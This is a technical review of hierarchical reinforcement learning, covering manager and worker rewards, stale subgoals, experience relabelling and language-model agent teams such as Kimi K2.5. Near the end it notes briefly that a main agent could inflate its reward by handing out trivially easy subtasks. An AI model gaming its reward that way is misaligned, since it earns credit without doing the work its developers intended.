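In HiTS, the manager sets a deadline with each subgoal. The worker gets a reward of 1 if it is at the subgoal when the deadline arrives and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by being early. It observes how many steps are left, and when the count reaches zero the manager sets the next subgoal. The worker still does not see the task reward. The manager receives that reward minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal, which discourages it from setting a new one at every step.

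Gürtler and colleagues prove that combining deadlines with hindsight actions keeps the manager's records valid as the worker improves, provided the agent does not affect the moving parts of the world. Hitting a tennis ball with a racket breaks this condition, but only for a moment. During training, the manager's deadlines moved closer to the moment of contact.

HiTS and HAC were compared on three tasks with moving parts. In Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right time to be able to use it later. HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while HAC stalled at about 40%. Some HAC runs solved the task and then lost the solution as the worker got faster. In the tennis task, HAC's performance fell after about 1.5 million steps, again because the worker got faster, while HiTS reached a success rate of about 40% within 20 million steps. In Drawbridge, a ship that can't brake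 has to wait before unfurling its sails so that it arrives just after the bridge opens. HiTS learned the right timing, but HAC could not reproduce the wait once its worker had become fast. HiTS's results on Platforms and the tennis task varied a lot between runs.

Gürtler and colleagues also tried adding a time to HAC's subgoals, so that each specified a place and the step of the episode at which the worker should be there. This made HAC worse on Platforms. If the worker missed the specified time, it kept pursuing a subgoal it could no longer achieve and got "stuck" until it had used up its allowance of actions. HiTS avoids this because control always returns to the manager at the deadline.

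A deadline doesn't help with surprises, however, because HiTS can't cancel a subgoal early. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022) added a way to cancel one in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*. At every step, their manager computes the subgoal it would set now and compares it with the current one, adjusting for the time the current one has left. It reuses the random noise from the original choice, so any difference comes from the state and not from exploration.

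They tried two tests for replacing a subgoal. One is close to the interruption rule: the manager switches if the proposal's Q-value is higher by more than half the usual spread of its Q-values. The margin prevents it from switching over trivial differences. The other test compares the velocities that the two subgoals require, and the manager switches if they differ by more than their average speed. Suppose the current subgoal is 10 units east and the proposal is 10 units north, each with five steps to go. Both require a speed of 2 units per step, but the velocities differ by about 2.8, so the manager switches. If the proposal were in the same direction at half the speed, the difference would be 1 and the average speed 1.5, so the manager would keep the current subgoal. This test doesn't use Q-values directly, but it still depends on a manager that has learned from task reward which subgoal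 to propose.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also had to make the manager discount later rewards by the number of steps instead of once per subgoal. Otherwise, the manager could make a disaster 100 steps away count for less by setting many short subgoals before it.

Their method had a higher success rate than HiTS on four of seven benchmarks. These included randomised versions of Drawbridge and Platforms, in which the bridge opens after 400, 500 or 600 steps and the platforms sometimes freeze. In randomised Drawbridge, the ship can pass 63 steps after the bridge starts to open, and many of the manager's interruptions came within 100 steps of when it started. The interruptions were more spread out on Platforms. Bortkiewicz and colleagues say this is because a frozen platform doesn't always require a new plan straight away.

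### How long should a goal last?

A simpler way to avoid stale goals is to shorten the goal period. With a period of one step, no goal can go stale, but the manager has to decide as often as a flat agent, and the worker has no time to carry out a goal that takes more than one step.

Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, measured this trade-off in a neural network that solves coloured-grid puzzles by repeatedly updating its internal state. A slow module acts as the manager and sets a direction for a fixed number of updates, and a fast module acts as the worker. Training combines the error on the puzzles with a small penalty for moving in other directions, so the worker learns from the task as well as from the manager's goals. The error was 1.640 without any goals, 1.674 with a new goal at every update, and 1.544 with a new goal every three updates. It stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 when goals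 lasted three to eight updates. Chadha concludes that stale goals do less harm than goals that change too often.

The evidence for this is weak. Chadha repeated only the two best settings, and five runs with P = 3 averaged 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The 1.544 is close to the best of those five (1.540), and the differences between longer periods could be noise. The gap between setting a new goal at every update and using no goals is also smaller than one standard deviation. In addition, the puzzles don't change while the network is working on them, so a goal can go out of date only because the network's own state has changed.

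The agent can also learn when to replace a goal. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, did this with language models that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, ALFWorld, and shop on a simulated website, WebShop. At each turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal, such as "clean the cup", or switch to a new one, and then chooses an action. The training signal for this decision depends on the switching gain:

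gain = V(new subgoal) − V(current subgoal)

Both values are estimates of future task reward, so this is a learned form of the interruption rule. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the gain from switching is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Say the model switches 30% of the time. When it switches, its signal is (1 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.21, which makes switching more likely next time. When it keeps the subgoal, the signal is (0 − 0.3) × 0.3 = −0.09, which makes keeping less likely. The actions are also trained on task reward, so the model has the values that a blind worker lacks.

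Peng and colleagues found that their models switched subgoals often early in training and later learned to keep one for several turns. The same method worked less well with a smaller model. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that on more than half of all turns the smaller model replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent with accurate values could reconsider its option at every step and do no worse, but the smaller model's values were probably not accurate enough for that.

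Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added two penalties of 0.1 to the training signal, one for replacing a subgoal after a single turn and one for keeping it for eight turns or more. On ALFWorld, the share of turns with a premature switch fell from 55% to 7%, and the share with an old subgoal still in place fell from 15% to 10%. Success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. Most of the gain came from the penalty for switching too early. With three runs per setting, they could not establish whether the penalty for keeping old subgoals improved success at all. Larger penalties made both problems less frequent but lowered success.

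Their measure of staleness also only counts turns. It treats a subgoal as stale after eight turns even if the subgoal is still useful, and it doesn't detect when a change in the environment makes a two-turn-old subgoal pointless. They chose eight because an episode has 50 turns and solved ALFWorld tasks involved 5.6 subgoals on average, or about nine turns per subgoal.

Another approach is to let events trigger the manager's decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this for drones and communication networks, and lists congestion, a low battery and a shrinking safety margin as possible triggers. Klissarov and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent, JARVIS-1, that makes a new plan as soon as the game reports an error. Triggers like these work only for changes that someone has thought to detect. If the apple disappears but the path to it is clear, the worker can still reach its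 subgoal, so no error occurs.

Replanning also helps less when the first plan is better. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) tested a two-level robot controller with and without replanning. At first, replanning raised the success rate from 83.3% to 89.8%. After three rounds of further training taught the planner to make better initial plans, the benefit shrank to about 3 percentage points.

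### When the task changes

If the task reward changes, the manager keeps setting the old subgoal until it has updated its own learned values enough to reflect the change. Suppose the manager has learned a value of 1.0 for one subgoal and 0.5 for an alternative. The task then changes so that the old subgoal earns a reward of 0, while the alternative still earns 0.5. Assume there are no later rewards and the manager always chooses the subgoal with the higher learned value.

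The manager makes one update per goal period. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves the old subgoal's value a tenth of the way to 0:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (0 − Q) = 0.9 × Q

The value falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48. It first drops below 0.5 after the seventh update, so the manager sets the old subgoal seven times before it switches. With c = 10, that takes 70 steps. The worker pursues the old subgoal throughout, and if it is good at reaching that subgoal, it earns as much goal reward as before the change.

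The delay grows with the goal period and with how much more the manager values the old subgoal than the alternative. With c = 20, it would be 140 steps. If the alternative were worth only 0.1, the manager would need 22 updates. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the manager's values less stable when rewards are noisy.

Interrupting the worker doesn't solve this problem, because the interruption rule relies on the manager's values, which are themselves out of date. For the first six updates, the old subgoal still has the higher value, so the rule would keep it in force. An improvement elsewhere can be harder to detect than a loss. If the old subgoal still gave a reward of 1.0 but the alternative now gave 2.0, a manager that always chose the subgoal with the higher value would never try the alternative, so it would never update that value. The manager needs some exploration,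 such as the random goals in FeUdal Networks.

A manager that learns from stored experience could take much longer to adapt. Nachum and colleagues gave each level of HIRO a store of 200,000 records. Each of the manager's records covers a whole goal period, so with c = 10 a full store would hold 2 million steps. If every record concerned the old subgoal and the manager learned equally from all of them, the average payoff would fall below 0.5 only once more than half of the records came from after the change, which would take about a million steps. Relabelling the subgoals in the old records wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the rewards stored with them. HIRO's benchmark doesn't test for this, since each task's reward rule stays the same throughout training. Ant Maze has a new target in each training episode, but the manager can observe where it is.

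The worker's records, however, stay valid after the change because they contain only goal rewards. Dayan and Hinton's system similarly kept its knowledge of the maze when the goal moved.

### When the worker changes

Even when the world and the task stay fixed, the manager's experience goes out of date as the worker learns. Suppose that early in training, HIRO's manager set the subgoal "four units east" and the untrained worker moved the ant one unit north. The manager's record now links that subgoal with whatever task reward the ant collected in the north. The record is misleading because a trained worker given the same subgoal would move the ant east.

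A manager could avoid the problem by learning only from fresh experience, as most earlier goal-setting methods did, but it would then need much more experience. HIRO keeps the old records and relabels them, replacing each original subgoal with one that would probably make the current worker take the same actions as the old worker did. The new subgoal is then consistent with the actions, task reward and final state in the record.

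To find such a subgoal, HIRO gives each candidate g̃ the score

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state under the candidate goal. The sum runs over all c steps of the goal period, and the goal transition updates the candidate at each step. The worker explores by adding noise drawn from a bell curve to its actions, so the score rises and falls with the log-probability of the recorded actions. The candidate with the highest score is the one that makes those actions most likely.

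For example, suppose the goal period is two steps, each action is a single number, and the recorded actions are 0.2 and 0.4. Under the original subgoal, the current worker would choose 0.9 and 0.8. The squared differences are 0.49 and 0.16, so the score is −0.325. Under another candidate, it would choose 0.3 and 0.4, for a score of −0.005. HIRO therefore puts the second candidate in the record.

HIRO can't search every possible subgoal, so it compares ten:

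- the original subgoal
- the movement the ant actually made during the goal period
- eight random subgoals, drawn from a bell curve centred on that movement

The bell curve's spread is 5 units along each floor axis, a quarter of the range of subgoals the manager can set.

The actual movement is often a sensible choice, and HAC always uses it for its hindsight actions, but it is not always the best fit. If the current worker usually covers only half the distance it is set, the subgoal that best explains a movement of one unit is two units away. HIRO's relabelled records therefore show the manager which subgoals to set for its current worker, while HAC's show what would happen if the worker were perfect.

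Nachum and colleagues tried several alternatives in preliminary tests, and none worked as well. One kept the original subgoal and weighted each record by how likely the current worker would be to take the same actions, compared with the old worker. This is correct on average, but the weight is a product over all the steps in the goal period. If each of ten actions is 25% more likely under the current worker, the record counts about nine times as much. If each is 20% less likely, it counts about a tenth as much, so a few records can dominate the training. Another alternative was to look for a subgoal that would bring this weight close to 1, but one may not exist.

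To measure how much relabelling contributes, the researchers trained HIRO without it, so the manager learned from its old records unchanged. This version could do quite well. Relabelling made a significant difference mainly on Ant Push and Ant Fall, the two tasks in which the ant has to move a block. This is probably because the worker has more to learn in these tasks, so its behaviour keeps changing for longer and more of the manager's records become misleading.

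In the version with a pre-trained, frozen worker, the worker never changes, so the manager's records can't go out of date and don't need relabelling. This version did better on Ant Gather, which led Nachum and colleagues to conclude that their correction was still imperfect. But the frozen worker also stopped exploring at random, which made it easier for the manager to learn what each subgoal would do, so accurate records may not fully explain the better result. The frozen worker did worse on the harder navigation tasks, which suggests that continued learning by the worker mattered more there than accurate records.

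Nachum and colleagues also tested relabelling for the worker, replacing its recorded subgoals with random ones so that it could learn about many subgoals from the same movement. This sped up learning at first, but performance soon levelled off. They suggest that the worker had to learn to reach almost any conceivable subgoal, not just those its manager was likely to set.

As recently as 2025, Wang and colleagues named the changing worker as a key challenge for hierarchical methods. Kim, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Level Synchronization*, argue that HIRO's method is too indirect because it only picks the most plausible of a few guessed subgoals. They build the worker from a type of neural network that can run backwards. Normally, the network turns a state and a subgoal into an action. In reverse, it takes the state and the recorded action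 and calculates the subgoal that would make the current worker choose that action. Kim and colleagues report that their method learned faster and performed better than HIRO on simulated ant tasks, including ones where the ant must push a block aside or use it as a bridge.

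## Does it help to let the worker see the task reward?

In FeUdal Networks, agents scored higher when the worker learned from the task reward as well as the goal reward. Director, a later system, also scored higher this way on standard benchmarks. In a foraging task where the quickest rewards don't lead to the best result, adding the task reward to the worker's training cut the score by two thirds. Few experiments change only the worker's reward, so much of the remaining evidence comes from comparing systems that differ in several ways.

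### Adding the task reward to the goal reward

The most direct test is an ablation in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The DeepMind team trained a "purely feudal" version of its agent, whose worker learned from goal reward alone. This version did worse than the full agent but better than three other altered versions: one with no goal reward and a manager that learned through the worker's actions, one that trained its manager with an ordinary policy gradient, and one that used destinations instead of directions as goals. The team concluded that letting the worker experience the task reward helps.

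Removing the worker's task reward therefore hurt performance less than removing its goal reward. The comparison is confounded, though, because the manager was also trained differently in the version without goal reward. The team presents the results as learning curves and doesn't quantify the gap between the worker without task reward and the standard one.

The team also varied α, the weight of the goal reward, between 0 and 1 while keeping the other training settings fixed. After 200 million observations, agents with a high α tended to score higher on Gravitar and Amidar, two games that require long-term planning. On other games, the best α was sometimes below 1.

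These plots don't cover a worker trained without the task reward. The task reward always has a weight of 1 and α is the weight on the manager's reward, so α = 0 means task reward alone and α = 1 means the two count equally. The task reward's share would vanish only as α grew without limit, and the team tested nothing between α = 1 and the purely feudal version.

Hafner, Lee and colleagues object in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) that giving the worker the task reward makes it unclear whether the manager is useful. If the worker can learn the task by itself, a high score doesn't show that the manager's goals were any good. The standard worker in their system, Director, therefore learns from goal reward alone.

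Director learns a model of its environment from images. The model condenses what the agent has observed into 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change, and both levels practise on these predictions. Every eight steps, the manager picks a goal g, which is a target for all 1,024 numbers. If the worker's action leads to state s′, its reward is

goal reward = (g · s′) / m²

where g · s′ multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, and m is the length of g or s′, whichever is longer. When the two lengths are equal, this is the cosine from FeUdal Networks, applied to the state itself and not to its change. If g has length 2 and s′ points in the same direction with length 1, the reward is only 2/4 = 0.5, so the worker has to match the size of the goal as well as its direction.

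Director's worker, rewarded only for reaching its manager's goals, learned to steer a four-legged robot through four mazes. The robot saw only through its own camera, and the task reward was zero except at the target. DreamerV2, the non-hierarchical agent that Hafner and colleagues built Director on, succeeded only in the smallest maze. A worker that never sees the task reward can therefore be part of a system that solves tasks a similar non-hierarchical agent can't.

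The comparison of worker rewards used more ordinary tasks, including 55 Atari games and 20 visual control tasks. In a second version of Director, the worker learned from both rewards, weighted 1.0 for goals and 0.5 for the task. The blind version learned many of the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues write that the task reward was "not as important as expected", but the blind version did worse than DreamerV2 overall. Adding the task reward closed the gap, and on Atari the second version had a higher median score than DreamerV2.

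Hafner and colleagues suggest that the manager's goals may be too coarse to specify every detail of a movement, and that a worker that also receives the task reward can fill in the rest. This fits the result from FeUdal Networks. But most of these benchmarks need little long-term planning, so they don't show whether the task reward would also have helped the worker in the mazes.

### When the goal contains the score

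Director's worker also learns more about the task reward than its reward formula suggests. In Pong, the manager set goals in which the on-screen score was higher. The worker could reach these goals only by winning points, so it was in effect learning from the task reward. In the survival game Crafter, the manager set goals in which the inventory display showed more wood and stone.

Director's environment model is another connection between the task reward and the worker. The model is trained to predict the task reward as well as the images, so the reward influences the 1,024 numbers that define the worker's goals. HIRO's ant has neither connection, because its goals consist only of positions, orientations and limb angles in the environment's own coordinates. The effect of withholding the task reward therefore depends on what the manager can put into a goal.

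The choice of goal space also affects which formula works best. Hafner and colleagues tried four goal rewards in Director. The three that multiplied the goal by the state did well, but HIRO's formula, the negative distance to the goal, did much worse. In the HIRO benchmark, distance had beaten the cosine. Hafner and colleagues suggest that multiplication lets the manager leave a feature out of the goal by setting it to zero, while the distance formula makes the worker match every feature. Leaving features out matters more when the goal is 1,024 learned numbers, as in Director, than when it is an ant's coordinates.

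### Can a worker learn to walk from the task reward?

HIRO's developers, Nachum and colleagues, found that it far outperformed the option-critic systems they tried. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of learning to walk from the task reward alone.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also reports that its agent scored about twice as high as option-critic on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, more than three times as high on Zaxxon and more than 20 times as high on Asterix, but about the same on Seaquest. This is weak evidence about the worker's reward, because option-critic had scored about as well as DQN, an older flat agent, and the DeepMind team's own flat agent was already much stronger than DQN.

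A 2019 study involving several of HIRO's developers gives a reason to doubt the explanation about walking. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and colleagues tested a method they called Switching Ensemble. They trained five flat agents, which controlled the ant's joints directly, on the task reward alone. During training, the program picked one of the five at random to control the ant for a number of steps, then picked again.

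Switching Ensemble did about as well as HIRO on three of four ant tasks, but not on Ant Push. Its agents must therefore have learned to walk without any goal reward. Compared with a basic flat agent, they explored in more varied ways because they took turns, and each update used the task reward from three steps instead of one. A single flat agent that also learned from several steps at a time made almost no progress, so the turn-taking was important. HIRO's results show that a worker can do well enough on such tasks without seeing the task reward, but they don't show that seeing it would have stopped the worker from learning to walk.

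### Rewarding the worker for the manager's progress

There is a middle course between hiding the task reward and giving it to the worker directly. In HAAR, a method from Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, the worker's reward is based on the manager's estimate of how much progress the agent has made. The manager chooses one of six skills every k steps. A skill is only a label, with no target state attached, so the worker can't be rewarded for getting closer to a target. Its reward for each of the k steps is

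worker's reward = (1/k) · [ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s and s′ are the states at the start and end of the k steps, R is the task reward collected in between, and V is the manager's estimate of the task reward still to come. The expression in brackets is the manager's advantage. Suppose k is 10, γ is 1, and the agent collects no task reward. If the manager's estimate rises from 5 to 7, the advantage is 2 and the worker gets 0.2 for each of the ten steps, including any that didn't help.

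HAAR's worker observes the robot's joints and the skill label, but not the walls or the target, which only the manager can detect, so HAAR keeps much of Dayan and Hinton's information hiding. It gives up reward hiding, whereas HIRO keeps reward hiding and gives up information hiding.

The manager's estimates are of little use before it has found any reward, so Li and colleagues started with skills from an earlier method, SNN4HRL. These skills already let the robot move in several ways. SNN4HRL keeps them frozen while its manager learns, whereas HAAR continues to train them.

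HAAR learned faster and reached better final results than SNN4HRL on all three tasks: a maze for a simulated swimmer, a maze for the ant, and a task like HIRO's Ant Gather. Each method was run five times. In the swimmer maze, HAAR's success rate was almost 100% after fewer than 200 rounds of training. These results show that adapting the skills helped, but Li and colleagues did not test workers that adapted the same skills using the task reward or a goal reward.

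Li and colleagues tested HIRO and HAC in the ant maze without the ant's map coordinates, so neither could properly measure the distance to a subgoal. Both did as badly as a flat agent. The failure shows how much these methods depend on suitable coordinates, not that workers do worse when they can't see the task reward.

HAAR's trained skills were also reusable. Li and colleagues moved the worker from the ant maze to a mirror image of it and to a spiral maze, and trained a new manager in each. The new systems learned significantly faster than ones that started with the original skills. The worker was useful in these similar mazes even though its reward, unlike a blind worker's, had come indirectly from the ant maze.

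### Why the rewards add up

A worker that earns a share of the manager's advantage can serve the task because the manager's estimates cancel over an episode. Suppose an episode has three goal periods, with no discounting. The manager's estimates at the start of each period are 5, 7 and 4, and the only task reward is 10 in the last period. The advantages are then

- 0 + 7 − 5 = 2
- 0 + 4 − 7 = −3
- 10 + 0 − 4 = 6

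They add up to 5, which is the total task reward of 10 minus the initial estimate of 5. The estimates of 7 and 4 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The worker can't change the initial estimate afterwards, so it can increase the sum only by earning more task reward.

Li and colleagues use this cancellation to argue that improving HAAR's worker also improves the agent's performance on the task. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi and colleagues extend the result to teams with up to three levels. Their method, HiMPo, gives workers the same kind of reward as HAAR does. In three-level teams, sub-managers get a share of the top manager's advantage plus the task reward their workers collect.

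Their theorem for workers states that a worker policy that maximises the worker's own reward also maximises the global objective, provided that discount factors are close to 1 and goals are fairly short. The proofs also assume that all agents have the same abilities and reward rules, and that the hierarchy's structure doesn't change after the first step.

The word "global" is a little misleading. The theorem's objective is the total task reward an individual agent can expect, which is the same for every agent because they are all alike. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will make sacrifices for one another.

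In both proofs, only one level changes at a time, but in practice both methods train all levels together. Li and colleagues found that HAAR reached the same success rate about twice as fast when they trained the levels together rather than in turn.

### Does the worker learn the manager's mistakes?

Because the estimates cancel, a mistake in one of them can leave the worker's best behaviour unchanged, but only if the worker gives enough weight to later rewards. Suppose the manager estimates a value of 5 at the start and wrongly gives a dead end a value of 10. If the agent enters the dead end, the advantage for that goal period is 0 + 10 − 5 = 5. The episode then ends without any task reward, so the next advantage is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The total is −5, which correctly reflects a bad outcome.

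HAAR's worker has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. In the ant tasks, a skill eventually lasts 10 steps, so the next period is weighted by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Apart from a scaling factor common to both periods, the worker's total is 5 − 9.0 = −4.0, and it can still learn to avoid the dead end. In the swimmer maze, a skill lasts at least 500 steps, so the next period is weighted by at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The total is then 5 − 0.07 = 4.93, so the worker would learn to enter the dead end.

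With those settings, the approximation in HAAR's proof does not hold for the swimmer. The system still succeeded almost every time, probably because the maze was simple enough for the manager to learn accurate estimates. In a harder task, the worker could spend a long time training on the manager's inaccurate estimates.

HAAR's worker, like HiMPo's, can lose reward because the manager chose badly. This does little harm in HAAR, where the worker can change what each skill does. In HIRO, the same reward would teach the worker to stop going to subgoals that the manager had misused, so the manager would have trouble using them correctly later.

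### When the task reward is a distraction

Marzi and colleagues also tested giving workers the task reward directly. In their foraging task, ten agents collect resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource for an immediate reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which extends the episode and gives the agents time to earn more. The more valuable resources require several agents to work together. The researchers trained three versions with different worker rewards and ran each eight times. The table gives the average total reward, plus or minus the standard deviation.

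| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the manager's advantage | 1,467 ± 183 | 1,221 ± 138 | 1,168 ± 155 |
| Share of the advantage plus task reward | 1,682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

On the easy version of the task, adding the task reward raised the average score, though the scores overlap considerably. On the hard version, it lowered the score to about the same level as using the task reward alone, probably because the task reward immediately favours consuming a resource, while the benefit of delivering it comes later. HIRO's Ant Maze poses a similar problem, because the only route to the target first leads away from it.

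The results were different in an exploration task, where robots earn more for visiting some places than others. With three robots, workers trained on task reward alone scored 73, compared with 66 for those trained on the advantage. With five or seven robots, the two did about equally well. Consuming a resource early can end the foraging episode sooner, but visiting a valuable place early does much less harm, so the task reward is a better training signal in exploration.

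The middle level, however, did need the task reward. When Marzi and colleagues removed it from the sub-managers, scores fell by about half, to 33 with three robots and 67 with seven. A sub-manager sends several goals under each order from the top manager, and its share of the advantage is the same for all of them. Without the task reward that each worker collects, the sub-manager has no signal to separate the goals that worked from those that didn't.

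None of these versions hid the task reward from the worker completely, since even the advantage depends on it. The experiment compares direct and indirect ways of using the task reward, but does not show how a worker trained only to reach subgoals would have done.

### One manager with many workers

When several workers share a task reward, each worker's reward also depends on what the others do. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan avoid this with a method called FMH, which gives the task reward only to the top manager.

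"Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning" compares the manager's situation to the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal, such as a company's owner, depends on an agent whose interests may differ, and must set rewards that make the agent's work useful to the principal. In feudal multi-agent hierarchies (FMH), the manager sends each worker a message, and a rule written by the designers turns the message into a reward. The worker has no existing interests to overcome, so the manager's main problem is choosing the right message.

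In the main test, the manager is a "speaker" that can't move but can see which coloured landmark each "listener" should go to. The listeners can move but don't know which landmark is right. A listener's reward is minus its distance from the landmark the speaker named, so if the speaker names the red landmark when the target is green, the listener does best by going to red. The speaker's reward depends on how far the listeners are from their true targets.

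Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with DDPG and MADDPG, in which the speaker and listeners all learn from the task reward. MADDPG also uses every agent's observations and actions during training. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
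| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

FMH did no better than MADDPG with one listener and three landmarks, but it did much better with more listeners or more landmarks. The way the rewards are calculated helps explain this. With ten listeners, the task reward is an average over all ten, so a listener that moves one unit closer to its target raises it by only 0.1, which the movements of the other nine can easily hide. Under FMH, the same listener's reward rises by a full unit if the speaker has named the right landmark.

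FMH had other advantages. In the version with 12 landmarks, its listener practised for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn, and each message lasted for 8 of an episode's 25 steps. The designers also supplied a suitable set of subgoals. Ahilan and Dayan did not test FMH with listeners that also received the task reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding it.

In a second task, three listeners had to cover three of six landmarks without colliding. Only the listeners received a penalty for collisions. By the end of an episode, FMH covered more than twice as many of the correct landmarks as MADDPG. Both MADDPG and DDPG had more than four times as many collisions as FMH.

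Splitting the rewards this way would also help when a bomb lies on the way to a sensible subgoal. If the penalty went to HIRO's worker instead of its manager, the worker could learn to go around the bomb even when the manager specified only the destination. But the designer has to know in advance which penalties should go to the worker.

### How much does the worker's reward explain?

The worker's reward may matter less than where the hierarchy leads the agent to explore. Nachum and colleagues tested this in their 2019 study by separating the experience an agent collects from the way it learns. They trained a flat "shadow" agent, with no manager, worker or goal reward, alongside HIRO. 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. When the shadow agent learned from the task reward over three steps at a time, it did about as well as HIRO on three of four tasks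 and slightly worse on Ant Maze.

They then tried to produce good experience without a hierarchy. Their method, Explore & Exploit, uses two flat agents, one that learns from the task reward and one that learns to reach random places. At regular intervals, the program picks which agent acts, choosing the task agent 80% of the time and the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time. Both learn from the same store of experience.

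Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on three of four tasks, all except pushing a block through a maze. Its goal-reaching agent is in effect a worker that has no manager and doesn't see the task reward, because its goals are unrelated to the task. On those three tasks, this agent helped by taking the ant to new places, not by pursuing well-chosen goals.

Keeping the two kinds of learning apart may still help. HIRO and Explore & Exploit both did worse when Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks for reaching goals and solving the task. However, this tested the effect of sharing a network, and the two parts still had different rewards.

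Director also benefited from giving its manager a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Hafner and colleagues found that Director couldn't learn the ant maze without this bonus. Giving the worker the bonus as well, instead of training it only to reach the manager's goals, made performance worse because the robot's leg movements became too chaotic.

Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchies also help when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. In one large ant maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that learned its values the same way.

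One reason is that distant goals give a weak training signal. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the goal is 10 steps away, wasting one step lowers the expected discounted reward from 0.904 to 0.895, a difference of 0.009. If the goal is 500 steps away, the difference is about 0.00007, which errors in the estimated values can easily hide. Good actions are much easier to distinguish from bad ones when the worker has a nearby subgoal.

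To test this explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy, judging its actions by whether they helped reach a nearby subgoal. It succeeded 55% of the time, closing about half of the gap between 16% and 90%. They attribute the rest to the recordings, where an action is more likely to be a good way to reach a place the agent visited soon afterwards than a distant place.

Their own method, SAW, uses both advantages during training but produces a flat policy, which chooses every action without being given subgoals. SAW first trains a low-level policy on nearby goals. It then trains the flat policy to reach distant goals by imitating the low-level one, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to its destination.

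SAW, a flat method, matched or beat HIQL on most of 20 datasets. In the largest maze for a humanoid robot, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. But in the largest ant maze with camera images, it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 47% for CRL, another flat method.

SAW's finished agent has no manager or worker, but its training still includes something like a blind worker, because the low-level policy learns only how to reach nearby places. The task in these tests is always to reach a particular state, with no smaller rewards along the way like those for consuming resources in the foraging task. The tests therefore can't show what would happen if the low-level policy also received such rewards.

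## Are workers in language-model agent teams blind in the same way?

In many current AI systems, one language model splits up a job and hands the parts to other models or to copies of itself. This main agent acts as the manager and the subagents as the workers. Unlike HIRO's worker, no subagent in the four systems described below, from 2025 and 2026, is trained only to carry out its instructions. One system trains only the main agent, and the other three reward the subagents at least partly for the team's final answer.

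Commercial developers rarely publish how they train their agent teams. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose developers explicitly described training the main agent by reinforcement learning. Other companies may train their systems differently.

All four systems can research questions on the web. The main agent writes a brief for each subagent, which searches for information and sends back a report.

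### Subagents that don't learn

According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the main agent learns during team training. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in training. Their work counts as part of the main agent's environment, much like the results of a web search. The main agent's reward is

λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(task)

The last term measures the quality of the final result. The first rewards the main agent for creating subagents, because it might otherwise do everything itself. On its own, that term would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it when subagents complete their subtasks. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over the course of training, leaving only the last term.

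The second term resembles the method of Kreidieh and colleagues, who added the worker's return to the manager's objective. It has a similar potential weakness, since the main agent could raise its reward by assigning very easy subtasks. Setting λ₂ to zero removes that incentive.

Moonshot froze the subagents partly because it is hard to tell which of them deserve credit for a result. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did. Reward hiding avoids this problem by rewarding each worker for carrying out its own order, but it requires a way to check whether the worker did so. Checking is easy in a maze but much harder when the order is to research a topic.

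On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the K2.5 team answered 78.4% of questions correctly and a single K2.5 agent answered 60.6%. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long reached 74.9% on BrowseComp, so much of the team's advantage there may come from keeping each agent's working text short. These comparisons don't show whether training the subagents would have helped.

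### Subagents that share the final result

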